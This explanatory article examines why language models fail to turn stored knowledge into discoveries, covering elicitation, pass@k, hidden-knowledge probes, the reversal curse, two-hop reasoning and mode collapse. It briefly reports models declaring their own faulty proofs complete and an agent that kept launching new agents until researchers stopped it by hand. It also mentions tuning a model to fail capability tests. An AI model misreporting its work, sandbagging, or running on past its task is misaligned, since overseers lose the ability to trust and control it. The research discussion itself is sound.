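# The gap between what AI systems know and what they contribute to original research, and how it is measured

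## What is the elicitation gap in research?

The elicitation gap is the difference between what a large language model achieves when simply given a task and what it achieves once someone has worked out how to get the best from it. Developers train these text-generating programs on a large share of what people have written, including much of the scientific literature. In research, the gap bears on a long-standing puzzle. For years, models could recall more science than any one person, but they produced few findings of their own unless a person chose the problem, suggested the method or picked out the good answer.

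In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)* (August 2023), Dwarkesh Patel asked Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, why models that had memorised nearly all of human knowledge had not made "a single new connection that has led to a discovery". Patel argued that a moderately intelligent person who had memorised that much would surely notice two things that cause the same symptom and see a cure. Amodei replied that the models were not yet skilled enough. But he conceded that their better recall should already count for something, and said, "I don't really have an answer to that." He thought this was most likely to change in biology, because discovery there depends on knowing many things.

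In February 2025, the economist Alex Tabarrok reprinted the question in Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh's Question* and recalled his own quip from 2023: "I think they have, we just haven't asked them." The quip is a fair statement of the elicitation hypothesis, though Tabarrok now found it less clear. In April, in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *AI 2027* (2025), Patel asked the blogger Scott Alexander and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo the same question. Alexander answered that people fail in the same way. English speakers use "happy", "hapless" and "perhaps" all their lives without noticing the common root, which looks obvious once they see it in a dictionary. Patel objected that some people do notice such things unprompted, such as David Anthony, who inferred from shared words for "wheel" and "cart" that the languages of India and Europe had a common source. Kokotajlo doubted that anyone had seriously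 tried to build software that makes a model look for connections, or to train one to do it, though Patel thought Google DeepMind had.

In *LLM Daydreaming*, which proposes a background process for pairing up stored ideas, Gwern called the puzzle genuine because models come close to insight when given "the right hints". Models had contributed new results in mathematics by 2026, so the claim that they have discovered nothing is out of date. The harder question is still whether help that leads a model to succeed draws out something the model already had or supplies what was missing.

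### A discovery that lay in the library

Patel's premise, that a cure can sit unnoticed in published papers, has a good historical case behind it. In 1986 Don Swanson, of the University of Chicago's library school, published an argument that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's syndrome, in which the blood vessels of the fingers close up in the cold. He drew the argument from two sets of articles. As he recounted in *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources* (1989), the two sets had no contact with each other, yet together they implied a treatment that nobody had proposed. The logic is short: if A changes B, and B goes wrong in disease C, then A may help with C. The trouble is that the people who read about A and B are often not the people who read about B and C. (Patel's own example in 2025, magnesium for migraine, is another of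 Swanson's.)

*Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989) describes a test of the idea at Albany Medical College. Researchers randomly assigned 32 patients to take capsules of fish oil or olive oil, without telling them which, then exposed them to cold and timed the onset of an attack. After six weeks on fish oil, the median time had risen from about 31 minutes to about 47. Among patients with the primary form of the condition who had previously had an attack when exposed to cold, five of eleven on fish oil did not have one at a later visit, compared with one of nine on olive oil. Patients whose Raynaud's was secondary to another disease did not benefit. Swanson cited an early report of the trial as support for his claim that unconnected literatures are a source of new knowledge. That seems fair, although the trial was small and supports the treatment only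 for the primary form.

Training a model on both literatures gives it every premise of Swanson's argument, but the model may never put them together. Whether it does depends partly on how models work.

### How a model produces an answer

A language model is a formula with billions of adjustable numbers. In the first stage of training, developers run text through the model, which assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word, and they adjust the numbers to make the actual next piece more probable. Over trillions of words, this process stores a great deal of information about the world in the numbers, though nobody can look up a fact there as in a database. To produce an answer, a program samples from the model, which means it picks the next piece of text at random according to the model's probabilities, appends it, and repeats. Because the picks are random, the same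 question can get a right answer once and a wrong one the next time, so researchers measure a success rate.

After that first pass comes post-training, in which developers train the model further on examples of good answers and with reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring answers more likely. This stage shapes how the model responds, including whether it follows instructions, how long it works on a problem, and what it refuses to do.

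A trained model usually runs inside a harness, the software that gives it tools, repeats its attempts, checks its answers and manages its memory. The guidelines from METR (2024), an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, ask for a harness that at least lets the model reason step by step, run commands and see the output, and continue tasks too long for the amount of text it can process at once. This kind of work is called elicitation, a term that covers any way of getting better work out of a trained model. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, also lists prompting a model to break a task into parts, generating many answers and choosing the best, and having several copies of a model criticise one another.

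A model's latent capability is whatever it can do under some form of elicitation, which can be far more than it does by default. *Learned but Not Expressed* (2026) reports that none of 300 ordinary responses from three models contained a particular unusual type of solution, although the same models could reconstruct such solutions when given targeted prompts.

### Three success rates and two differences

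Measuring the gap requires three success rates for the same model on the same problems. Default performance is the success rate when the model gets only the task, at its ordinary settings. Best unaided performance is the highest success rate anyone has found using any elicitation that contains no human idea about the particular problem. Guided performance is the success rate when a person also supplies such an idea, like which method to try.

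The elicitation gap is best unaided performance minus default performance. The effect of guidance is guided performance minus best unaided performance.

In a hypothetical example, a model is given 20 research problems and solves 2 by default. It solves 9 in the best available harness, and 14 when a mathematician also tells it which method to use on each problem.

| Condition (invented figures) | Solved, of 20 | Success rate | Difference from the row above |
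|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 2 | 10% | |
| Best unaided | 9 | 45% | 35 points: the elicitation gap |
| Guided | 14 | 70% | 25 points: the effect of guidance |
| Every problem solved | 20 | 100% | 30 points: unexplained |

The 30 points at the bottom could have several causes. The model may lack a fact, it may be unable to carry out the method even when told what it is, or the mathematician may have named the wrong method.

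METR's guidelines contain a usable rule for separating unaided from guided performance. If adding the same text to every task's prompt, such as the current date or an explanation of how the tools work, would fix a failure, METR treats the failure as "spurious" and tells evaluators to fix it. If the model needs a fact or hint specific to one task, METR counts the failure as a real limitation. By this rule, "check your answer before you submit it" is elicitation, and "try induction on the number of vertices" is guidance. METR calls its scheme "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses" and had not tested whether the categories hold up, but the rule works well enough for separating general help from a human idea.

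Nobody can try every harness, so the best unaided performance is only the best that anyone has found so far. Suppose a second team in the invented example builds a better harness and solves 12 problems without hints, while guided performance stays at 14. The elicitation gap grows from 35 points to 50 and the effect of guidance shrinks from 25 to 10, although the model has not changed. The strength of a claim that a model needed a human idea therefore depends on how hard researchers tried to get the result without one. METR's evaluation guide allows for "elicitation gaps" for much the same reason.

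### Many attempts, and who picks the right one

The simplest form of elicitation is to ask again. Researchers write pass@k for the probability that at least one of k sampled attempts is correct. One could estimate it by drawing k samples and looking for a success, but the result would swing widely from one trial to the next. Mark Chen and colleagues set out a steadier method in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). Draw a larger number of samples n, count the correct ones c, and compute

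pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k samples that contain no correct one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out a practical advantage: one batch of, say, 200 samples yields pass@1, pass@10 and pass@100 together.

If a model gives 2 correct answers in 100 samples, the formula gives a pass@1 of 1 − 98/100, or 2%. For k = 50, a group contains no correct answer only if both are among the 50 samples left out, which has a probability of 50/100 × 49/99, or about 25%. So pass@50 is about 75%. The shortcut 1 − 0.98⁵⁰ gives only 64%, and Chen and colleagues showed that it is too low on average. Both estimates are rough because they rest on only two correct answers. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) stresses that the formula also assumes the attempts are independent draws for the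 same prompt. A harness in which later attempts build on earlier ones breaks that assumption.

The rise from 2% to 75% makes the model look much better, but 75% is the chance that at least one of its answers is correct, and someone must still identify that answer. Chen and colleagues worked on computer programs, which can be checked with automatic tests. In mathematics, a proof checker, a program that verifies every step of a formally written proof, can do the same. There is no such test for a proposed migraine cure. If an expert reads fifty proposals and picks the sound one, the expert has contributed judgement that pass@k does not measure, and the result no longer counts as unaided. Models may be able to do some of this sorting themselves, since, as Gwern notes, judging an idea is easier than producing one. Whether they can needs to be measured in each field, because a high pass@k does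 not establish it.

### Fact, connection and judgement

In Swanson's case, "the model could not do it" could mean at least three things. The model may lack a fact, for example because its training text included no paper on fish oil and blood vessels. It may have the facts on both sides but never connect them. Or it may connect them, along with ten thousand other pairs, without indicating that this pair deserves a clinical trial.

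A missing fact has to come from outside, through a search tool or a person, but a hint may be enough to supply a missing connection. Alexander's distinction between figuring out and checking applies here, since a person shown the link between "happy" and "perhaps" accepts it at once. Because checking a link is so much easier than finding it, a model's success after a hint is hard to interpret. Someone who asks a model whether fish oil might help Raynaud's patients has already done most of what Swanson did, and a fluent explanation of why it would help shows that the model can check the link, not that it could have found it.

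Of the abilities that models lack, judgement is the one benchmarks measure worst. *We'll Be Arguing for Years* (June 2025), a commentary from the American research institute RAND, argues that almost anyone can combine a few known facts into a new one. The hard part is finding a result that is interesting and important, and researchers decide what counts as important partly by taste and fashion. The commentary found no case of a language model turning its training text into a new conceptual discovery. It also predicted that people who exchange ideas with models would find it hard to say afterwards how much credit the model deserved. That prediction has held up better than the finding, which reflected the situation in mid-2025.

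### What depends on the answer

Forecasters of automated research need to know why models fail. If most failures fall inside the elicitation gap, engineers can remove them with better software and more computation, without a new model, and progress could come abruptly. If most failures instead disappear only when experts give hints (the effect of guidance), expert ideas remain the bottleneck until models learn in training what the hints provided. In the 2025 Dwarkesh Podcast episode, Patel argued that anyone who thinks models lack only the general intelligence to use their vast memory should expect very large gains once they have it. Kokotajlo agreed that his own forecast took little account of this and might be too slow. Patel also said that perhaps timelines should be longer if it is very hard to build a training environment for discovery.

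The AI Security Institute thinks elicitation experiments might be a cheap way to help forecast AI capabilities. It cites research in which elicitation improved performance about as much as increasing training computation five- to twentyfold would have. Someone who tracks only default scores could underestimate capabilities by that much.

For safety testers, the danger is underestimating what a model can do. METR gives three reasons to test a model at its elicited best: people may modify it after release or theft, a large public will try many ways of prompting it, and a developer could have tuned it to fail the particular tests while keeping the ability. The same concern is reflected in the European Commission's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, released on 10 July 2025, which is voluntary, according to CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University. Developers who sign it must use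 state-of-the-art elicitation that minimises under-elicitation and matches what potential misusers could manage, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). Some of those misusers are experts who would supply their own hints, so testers concerned with misuse have reason to measure guided performance as well. However, guided performance overstates how well a model can do research without people.

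## How do researchers show that a model holds knowledge it does not use?

To tell whether a model lacks a fact or just doesn't use it, researchers need a way to detect stored facts without relying on the model to state them. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) compared what three models' outputs revealed about a set of facts with what their internal representations revealed.

### Knowledge as ranking

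Their definition of knowledge does not rest on a single reply. Take a question and a list of plausible answers, some correct and some not. Use the model to give every answer a score, then pair each correct answer with each incorrect one. The model's knowledge of the fact is

K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs)

A K of 1 means perfect knowledge, and random scoring would give about 0.5. The full definition also averages over different wordings of the question, but the experiment used only one wording per question to save computation.

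K depends on how the answers are scored. External scores use only the model's output probabilities. One is the probability that the model would produce the answer, which is the product of the probabilities of the answer's successive pieces. Another is the probability that the model replies "correct" when shown a proposed answer. The internal score uses hidden states, the lists of numbers that a model computes at each layer as it processes text. Gekhman and colleagues trained a linear classifier, which does little more than take a weighted sum of these numbers, to estimate whether an answer is correct. They say a model has hidden knowledge if its average K is clearly higher with the internal score than with the best external score.

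One of their examples asks which company produces the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine of the same name. These are the scores from Gemma 2 9B, a small model from Google:

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of producing it | Probability of judging it correct | Classifier's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
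| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

When asked the question directly, Gemma would usually answer BMW. When asked to judge proposed answers, it could not distinguish Volvo Buses from BMW Group. Only the classifier ranked both correct answers above the wrong ones, but it gave Volvo Buses less than a 50% chance of being correct. A K of 1 therefore means that the ranking is right, but doesn't imply high confidence in the correct answers.

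The full study tested Gemma and two other small open models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, on roughly 1,700 questions about who married whom, who wrote a book, which company makes a product and which label represents a musician. For each question, the researchers collected the model's most likely answer and 1,000 random samples, and had another model grade them. The reference answer was missing from these answers for 64% of questions, so the researchers added it.

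The internal score was higher than every external score for all three models and all four types of question. The average relative gap was 40%, the same as K rising from 0.5 to 0.7. The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama, mainly because Llama did well when asked to judge proposed answers. An ordinary prompt could therefore find much of what the classifier found in Llama.

### Right answers that never come out

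For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. In 9% of questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced it in any sample. In 7.2% of questions, the model also gave the correct answer a probability below 1%, so asking again would be of almost no use.

Gekhman and colleagues also measured how much the classifier could improve the models' answers. The models answered 21.2% of questions correctly when they always chose the most probable next piece of text. Accuracy rose to 23.7% when the classifier picked an answer from the 1,000 samples, and to 32.0% when the researchers first added the reference answer to any set of samples that lacked it.

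The first gain is part of the elicitation gap because the classifier had learned from other facts and nobody gave it any information about the question. The further 8.3 points, which make up most of the improvement, fall outside the gap because someone who already knew the right answer had to supply it to the classifier. Further training might move some of those points into the elicitation gap, since reinforcement learning changes which answers a model tends to sample.

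### Does the classifier learn the answers itself?

A classifier trained on labelled answers could learn the facts from those answers, and its success would then be weak evidence of what the model knows. Gekhman and colleagues guarded against this by removing training questions that also appeared in the test. For marriages, they also removed training questions about anyone who was an answer in the test, because a question about one spouse reveals the other. With these filters, the classifier, a weighted sum fitted to 2,000 other facts, has no obvious way to learn who makes the B58.

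The classifier could still learn a shortcut, such as favouring answers to which the model assigns a high probability. Invented wrong answers would have encouraged this, because models give them a low probability, so the researchers used wrong answers that the model itself had produced. They also trained mostly on questions that the model could answer, so that the classifier would learn to tell right answers from wrong ones and not just familiar subjects from unfamiliar ones. The unsampled answers are a useful check, because a classifier that merely favoured probable answers would have ranked them near the bottom.

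Experiments in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) suggest that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling stored associations, and that a model can produce a false answer based on a strong association through nearly the same internal computation as a true one. This is a serious problem for classifiers that judge single statements. Ranking rival answers to the same question is a harder test, and in the B58 case the classifier chose correctly despite such a false association, though one example does not rule out the problem in other cases.

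A model can also contain information that it does not use. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) describes two classifiers trained on the same hidden states, one to find the correct option and the other to predict the option the model would choose. The first was right more often than the model's own answers, so the correct option could sometimes be identified from the hidden states even when the model answered wrongly. A classifier's accuracy alone does not show whether the model uses such information, so researchers have to interfere with the information to find out. *From Parameters to Answers* (2026) deletes particular components of a hidden state and checks whether the deletion affects the answer.

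### Testing larger models from the outside

Outside researchers cannot train such classifiers on the leading commercial models because their internals are not public. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) relied on models' behaviour instead. They gave 13 models passages from Wikipedia, each cut off just before a name, date or other detail, and counted a fact as stored if the model could supply the missing detail more than half the time. They then asked four questions about the same fact without the passage, and counted it as recalled only if the model answered all four correctly more than half the time.

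GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the 2,150 facts by this measure. They failed to recall 26–34% of the facts when they had to answer immediately, and 11–12% when they could reason first. Reasoning therefore eliminated more than half of the failures, and those failures are part of the elicitation gap because the reasoning added no human ideas about the question.

However, part of the difference between storage and recall comes from the tests. A fact counted as stored if the model succeeded on either of two tasks, but as recalled only if it succeeded on all four questions, and a passage of about a hundred words may itself give clues. The better evidence is that, in models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that were stored but not recalled, compared with only 5–20% of those that were not stored. If reasoning merely helped the models guess, the difference would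 probably be smaller.

The gap between what the model stored and what it recalled was wider for obscure facts. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited fifth, but without reasoning it recalled 84.6% and 63.3% of them, respectively. This is a concern for anyone hoping for discoveries like Swanson's, because the papers he combined were far more obscure than most of Wikipedia.

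Calderon and colleagues suggest that hidden knowledge may be knowledge that a model recalls only in some contexts, so the right prompt would bring it out. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) tests something close to this by giving the model only the first piece of the correct answer, often less than a word, and having it produce the rest. As a control, the researchers supply the first piece of wrong answers of the same type to which the model assigns equal probability. This requires more of a model than choosing from a list does, but someone must still know the correct answer to provide the hint.

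### Facts that work in only one direction

Discovery also requires a model to recall a fact in whichever direction the problem calls for. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found that models could fail to do this. They fine-tuned GPT-3 (trained it a little further) on invented facts such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". The model produced the right name 96.7% of the time when given the description, but produced the description only 0.1% of the time when given the name. When the training sentences put the name first and the test gave the description, the model assigned the correct name no more probability than a random one.

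The same pattern appeared with real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given those parents' names, it identified the famous child only 33% of the time. It could make the reverse inference when the fact was in the prompt, so the failure did not come from faulty logic.

The reversal curse seems to come partly from how developers train models. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that on one version of the test, Llama scored 0%, while GLM, which has a different training objective, scored about 80%. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, argued that more text would not fix it, because most facts are rare even in trillions of words. They trained models on text in both directions, keeping names intact, and the models did much better on reversed questions.

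The reversal curse is much weaker in newer models, at least for facts from Wikipedia. Calderon and colleagues found that GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the facts it had stored when asked in the original direction and 74% when asked in reverse. Reasoning cut the difference from nine points to two. In multiple-choice form, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones. They conclude that models learn the association in both directions but fail to recall it in one.

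The newer result shows that current models handle ordinary facts better, but it does not show that a model can reverse a fact that appeared in its training text in only one form, which is how researchers often encounter obscure findings. A list of options lets the model work in the direction it learned. A model that has learned only "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" may not be able to name her son, but if Tom Cruise is on the list, it can start from his name and recall hers. Training text may also state many Wikipedia facts in both orders, whereas Berglund and colleagues made sure that their invented facts appeared in only one.

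### Two facts from separate documents

Swanson's argument needs two facts and a link between them. Researchers study a simple version of this with two-hop questions, such as "Who is the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*?", where a model must first find John Lennon and then Yoko Ono. Real examples are hard to interpret because a model may have seen the name in the question and the answer together in training, and so not need the step between them. Yang, Kassner and colleagues point this out in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, and they excluded questions for which it might have happened.

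Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, avoided the problem by inventing the facts. In one document Russ is married to Hay, and in another Hay was born in a city called Showing. They fine-tuned four models, including GPT-4o, on hundreds of such pairs. For some pairs, the training also included the combined question and its answer, to teach the models the task. They then tested the models on pairs for which the training had included only the separate facts, with questions such as where Russ's spouse was born.

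The models had learned the individual facts, and they usually got the combined answer right when they could write out the intermediate step. When they had to answer immediately, their accuracy was no better than chance. Forcing a model to store the first fact in earlier layers than the second did not help, and neither did training it to represent the missing name internally. Balesni and colleagues suspect that a model learns "Hay" in one form as an answer and in another as the start of a question, so the output of the first lookup does not work as input to the second. Writing the name down avoids this mismatch because the model then reads it like any other word.

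Llama 3 8B did better under other conditions. It could sometimes combine the facts without writing out intermediate steps when they had been in the same training document, or when both were in the prompt. It could also sometimes do this when only one fact was new, such as when it learned that an invented person's favourite programming language was Scala and then gave a fact about Scala that it already knew. Accuracy in this version was about 20%, which is low but well above chance. Balesni and colleagues therefore warn against drawing broad conclusions from either the failures or the successes.

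Recent work shows that the weakness persists under similar conditions. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) repeated the version with one new fact. Ordinary fine-tuning gave 17% accuracy, compared with a ceiling of about 66% when the question named the intermediate item. A different method of writing the new facts into the model raised the score. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models with up to 8 billion parameters, trained from scratch on up to a trillion pieces of text, on very simple two-hop questions with all the facts in the prompt. The best model reached about 50%, compared with 33% for guessing, and most of the advantage over guessing disappeared when the researchers added irrelevant text.

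Neither result is strong evidence about the leading models of 2026, which are larger and usually reason before they answer. The limit also doesn't look permanent. *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026) describes a training method that makes models almost as accurate on two-hop questions without written steps as with them. Two-hop questions of this kind are already mostly solved for models that can write out their steps, provided they know which steps to take.

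### When scattered evidence does add up

Models can also form a connection during training that no document states. Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances between known cities and five places with names like "City 50337". No document said what City 50337 was, and the known cities were all at least 2,000 km away, so the model could not simply copy a neighbour's location. When asked afterwards to identify the five places, without written reasoning or any of the distances in the prompt, the model named the right city 56% of the time on average. It could also often pick out a typical food of the city's country from a list that included foods from neighbouring countries.

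In another task, models learned which of two coins was more biased from documents that each recorded a single flip. Telling a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that does so 80% of the time, with reasonable confidence, takes at least 122 flips, so the models must have combined evidence from many documents. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks the researchers gave both models. But performance was erratic, and it was poor when the hidden structure was more complex, such as a mixture of two mathematical functions.

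The inference probably succeeded here, but failed for Russ and Hay's city, because thousands of examples gave evidence about the same hidden value, and a model that identified City 50337 as Paris could predict every one of them better. Training therefore rewarded the inference. Combining the separate documents about Russ and Hay did not make anything in them easier to predict. Swanson's two literatures look more like the Russ and Hay case, since a model can predict the text of a paper on fish oil quite well without connecting it to Raynaud's syndrome. *Connecting the Dots* also used narrow datasets built around the hidden values, whereas ordinary training text is full of irrelevant material.

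### From hidden facts to hidden discoveries

The experiments showing that models hold facts they never state do not show that models probably hold discoveries too. The facts in *Inside-Out* and *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* were already on record, so a model could have read them. Swanson's conclusion was not on record anywhere, so a model could hold all his premises and still contain nothing that corresponds to it.

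The methods also depend on people who know the answers. Gekhman and colleagues needed reference answers to train their classifier, grade the samples and add correct answers the model had not produced. An undiscovered treatment has no reference answer, so a high score from the classifier would only be a reason to run a trial. A research idea also has several parts, but according to *Structured but Silent* (2026), research on the difference between hidden states and outputs has mostly dealt with single properties, such as whether a statement is true.

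Two-hop questions also leave out the hardest part, which is choosing which facts to combine. The question "Where was Russ's spouse born?" already specifies which facts to look up, first the spouse and then the birthplace. Swanson had no such question to work from. Even the 2,150 facts that Calderon and colleagues used make about 2.3 million possible pairs, and without such a question a model would need a reason to try the right ones.

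To show convincingly that a model holds a hidden discovery, researchers would have to start with conclusions that no training document states. They would collect true ones and equally plausible false ones, hide from the model anything that reveals which are which, and check whether its internal scores favour the true ones before anybody has tested them. Somebody would still have to come up with the candidate conclusions.

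## Why would a model fail to connect what it knows unless someone directs it?

There are at least six explanations for why a model can know every premise of a discovery and never draw the conclusion. Several could be true at once, but they differ on whether a person's hint only triggers an ability the model already has or does the part of the work that the model can't do.

### Nothing starts the search

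A chatbot computes only when someone sends it a prompt, and then only about what the prompt asks. People's minds keep working between tasks and occasionally make a connection unrelated to what they were doing. Gwern got the idea for his 2025 essay on the subject this way, while writing about video games. He suspects that language models miss discoveries partly because they have no such background process.

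Gwern proposes a daydreaming loop as a remedy. A program picks two concepts at random from a database and asks a model for a non-obvious connection between them, such as a hypothesis or an analogy. A model prompted to act as a critic then scores the result from 1 to 10 for novelty, coherence and usefulness. Results with high scores go back into the database, where the program can pair them with other concepts. Gwern thinks pairs are enough because the loop can reach in two stages an idea that needs three facts, as long as one of the pairs looks interesting enough to keep.

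Some invented figures give a sense of the cost. A database of a million concepts contains

1,000,000 × 999,999 / 2 ≈ 500 billion pairs

and at a tenth of a cent per pair, one pass through all of them would cost about $500 million. A large AI company could afford that. Sorting the results would be harder. If the critic wrongly approved one worthless pair in 10,000, people would have to read about 50 million worthless ideas, and even one in a million would leave 500,000. Each idea that went back into the database would also create a million new pairs, or another $1,000 of work.

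Gwern proposes trying only some of the possible pairs. Based on the human brain, he guesses that the background search would take at most 20 times as much computation as the ordinary work. He also writes that a good solution might cost about 100 times as much per task as the model alone, which is hard to reconcile with that upper bound. Neither figure comes from a measurement. He expects few users to pay 20 times the price for an occasional insight, so companies might run the search mainly to produce training data for cheaper models.

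A more selective search would take less computation. Alexander told Patel in *2027 Intelligence Explosion* (the 2025 podcast episode about the AI 2027 scenario) that there are too many combinations of words for a model to compare them all, so it would need better rules of thumb. He compared this to the way a chess engine picks out promising moves because it cannot examine every one. Gwern is less hopeful about shortcuts, because the most distant and unlikely pairs may be the ones that matter.

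The evidence for this explanation is indirect. Kokotajlo notes that the first pass of training does little to reward making connections. That fits the two-hop experiments, in which models mostly failed to combine facts from separate documents when nothing in training rewarded it. But many people have directed models to look for connections. Tens of millions had used chatbots seriously by the time Gwern wrote, and he concedes that there should have been at least some breakthroughs. If models had needed only direction, somebody would probably have provided it by accident well before 2026.

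### Post-training narrows the output

A search also fails if the model keeps producing the same few ideas. Researchers call this mode collapse, and many of them attribute it to post-training.

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, measured how much models repeat themselves. They gave each of 25 models 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations and collected 50 responses to every request, at settings that allow a lot of randomness. To compare the responses, they converted each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. Two identical lists have a similarity of 1. In 79% of cases, a model's 50 responses to a request had an average similarity above 0.8, whereas responses paired at random from the whole collection scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Different models also gave similar responses, with average similarities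 of 0.71 to 0.82, and two of Alibaba's Qwen models produced the same motto for a self-help page word for word.

These numbers are less striking against a fairer baseline. Two answers to the same request share a topic and format, so they resemble each other more than answers to unrelated requests do, even if their ideas differ. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found that 20–32% of pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request also had a similarity above 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so part of the effect remains. We don't know how much of it is specific to models, because nobody collected human answers to the same requests.

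Schaeffer and colleagues also examined what 15 newer models wrote when asked for a metaphor about time. Of the 750 responses, 80.5% compared time to a river. Thirteen other comparisons, such as a pickpocket and a glacier, appeared at least seven times each, and 23 more were rarer. Most of this variety came from responses that offered several metaphors, since 26 of the 37 comparisons never appeared in a response that settled on one. So the models could produce unusual metaphors but seldom chose them when they gave a single answer.

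In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) get more varied answers from a model by asking for several at once with a probability for each, as in "Generate 5 jokes about coffee and their corresponding probabilities". A program then picks one at random according to those probabilities. Zhang and colleagues report that in creative writing this made the output 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as a direct request did, with no loss of factual accuracy. They attribute the lack of variety to the people who rate responses for post-training, who systematically prefer familiar text.

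The probabilities may contribute little to the method's benefit. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the method with a prompt that just asks for all the answers at once. With up to 100 answers per question, GPT-4o's coverage was 93% with the plain request and 87% with probabilities, while a small Llama model's was 92% and 94%. Any gain from either prompt is part of the elicitation gap.

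Comparing finished models cannot show that post-training caused the narrowing. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites better evidence from work that followed models through training. Diversity persisted through the stage in which models learn from example answers, then fell in the next stage, when developers train them towards responses that people prefer. Raters' tastes may explain the fall, but *Sample What You Say* (2026) lists another possible explanation, called sharpening, in which training makes the model's already likely answers even more likely.

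The weak point of this explanation is that findings about metaphors may not apply to research ideas. None of these experiments checked whether the more varied output included a better hypothesis, and most unusual ideas are wrong. The closest evidence comes from problems with checkable answers. *PRISM* (2026) reports that models repeat the same solution patterns on these problems, so extra samples help less.

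### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

Post-training also makes models much better at mathematics and programming, mainly through reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Researchers disagree about whether this teaches a model to solve new problems or only makes it more likely to give answers it could already produce.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by comparing models' pass@k before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with few attempts. As k rose to 256 or more, the base models matched or overtook them, according to *Does RL Incentivize Reasoning in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, a summary from DAIR.AI's online academy.

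A hypothetical example shows how the curves can cross, so that the better model loses. Suppose a base model has a 2% chance per attempt of solving each of 90 problems in a set of 100, and no chance on the other ten. After training, it solves 60 of the problems every time and never solves the other 40.

| Attempts per problem (invented figures) | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8% | 60% |
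| 55 | 60% | 60% |
| 256 | 89% | 60% |

In this example, training made rare successes reliable, but the trained model can no longer solve 30 problems that the base model could. The trained model is therefore the better choice for someone with one attempt, while the base model is better for someone with 256 attempts and a way to recognise a correct answer.

Yue and colleagues concluded that the training they studied did not give models abilities that their base models lacked. If so, it helped by eliciting abilities the base models already had. Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia replied in *ProRL* (2025) that earlier experiments had stopped training too early and covered too few kinds of task. They trained a small model for much longer on more varied problems, and it solved some that its base model had failed to solve in every attempt.

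Neither kind of result is conclusive. A base model that fails 1,000 times could still have a success rate of up to about 0.3%, so its failures don't prove that it lacked the ability. One right answer in 1,000 attempts may be a guess, particularly if the answer is only a number. The two findings are also compatible, since short training could mostly make existing abilities more reliable while longer training adds new ones.

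By late 2026, researchers were working on training methods that might preserve unusual answers that ordinary training would discard. *PRISM* describes some that give extra reward for rare outcomes or for exploring, and notes that adding more worked solutions is not enough if training collapses them into one dominant approach. Even if these methods preserve unusual answers, someone must still recognise which one is worth keeping.

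### Generating ideas and judging them

On this view, models already produce good ideas, but the good ideas are lost among bad ones. Gwern's daydreaming loop assumes that judging an idea is easier than having one, so it depends on this view being false or the problem being fixable.

Some evidence from mathematics supports Gwern. In the First Proof challenge of February 2026, ten mathematicians posted research problems they had solved but whose proofs, each five to seven pages long, they had not published. Armstrong, Kempe and Munos spent a week trying to solve the problems with AI models, as they describe in *Takeaways from the First-Proof Trenches*. They believed they had solved two, though they were still checking the proofs. Models told to audit a proof with "ruthless rigor" found errors even when they could not prove the statement themselves.

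The same models declared their own faulty proofs complete so often that Armstrong and colleagues lost count. They got better results by having one model rewrite every step of an argument and another check the rewritten version. Models also had trouble stopping. When told it could use any number of agents, one kept launching new ones for hours, until the researchers shut it down by hand.

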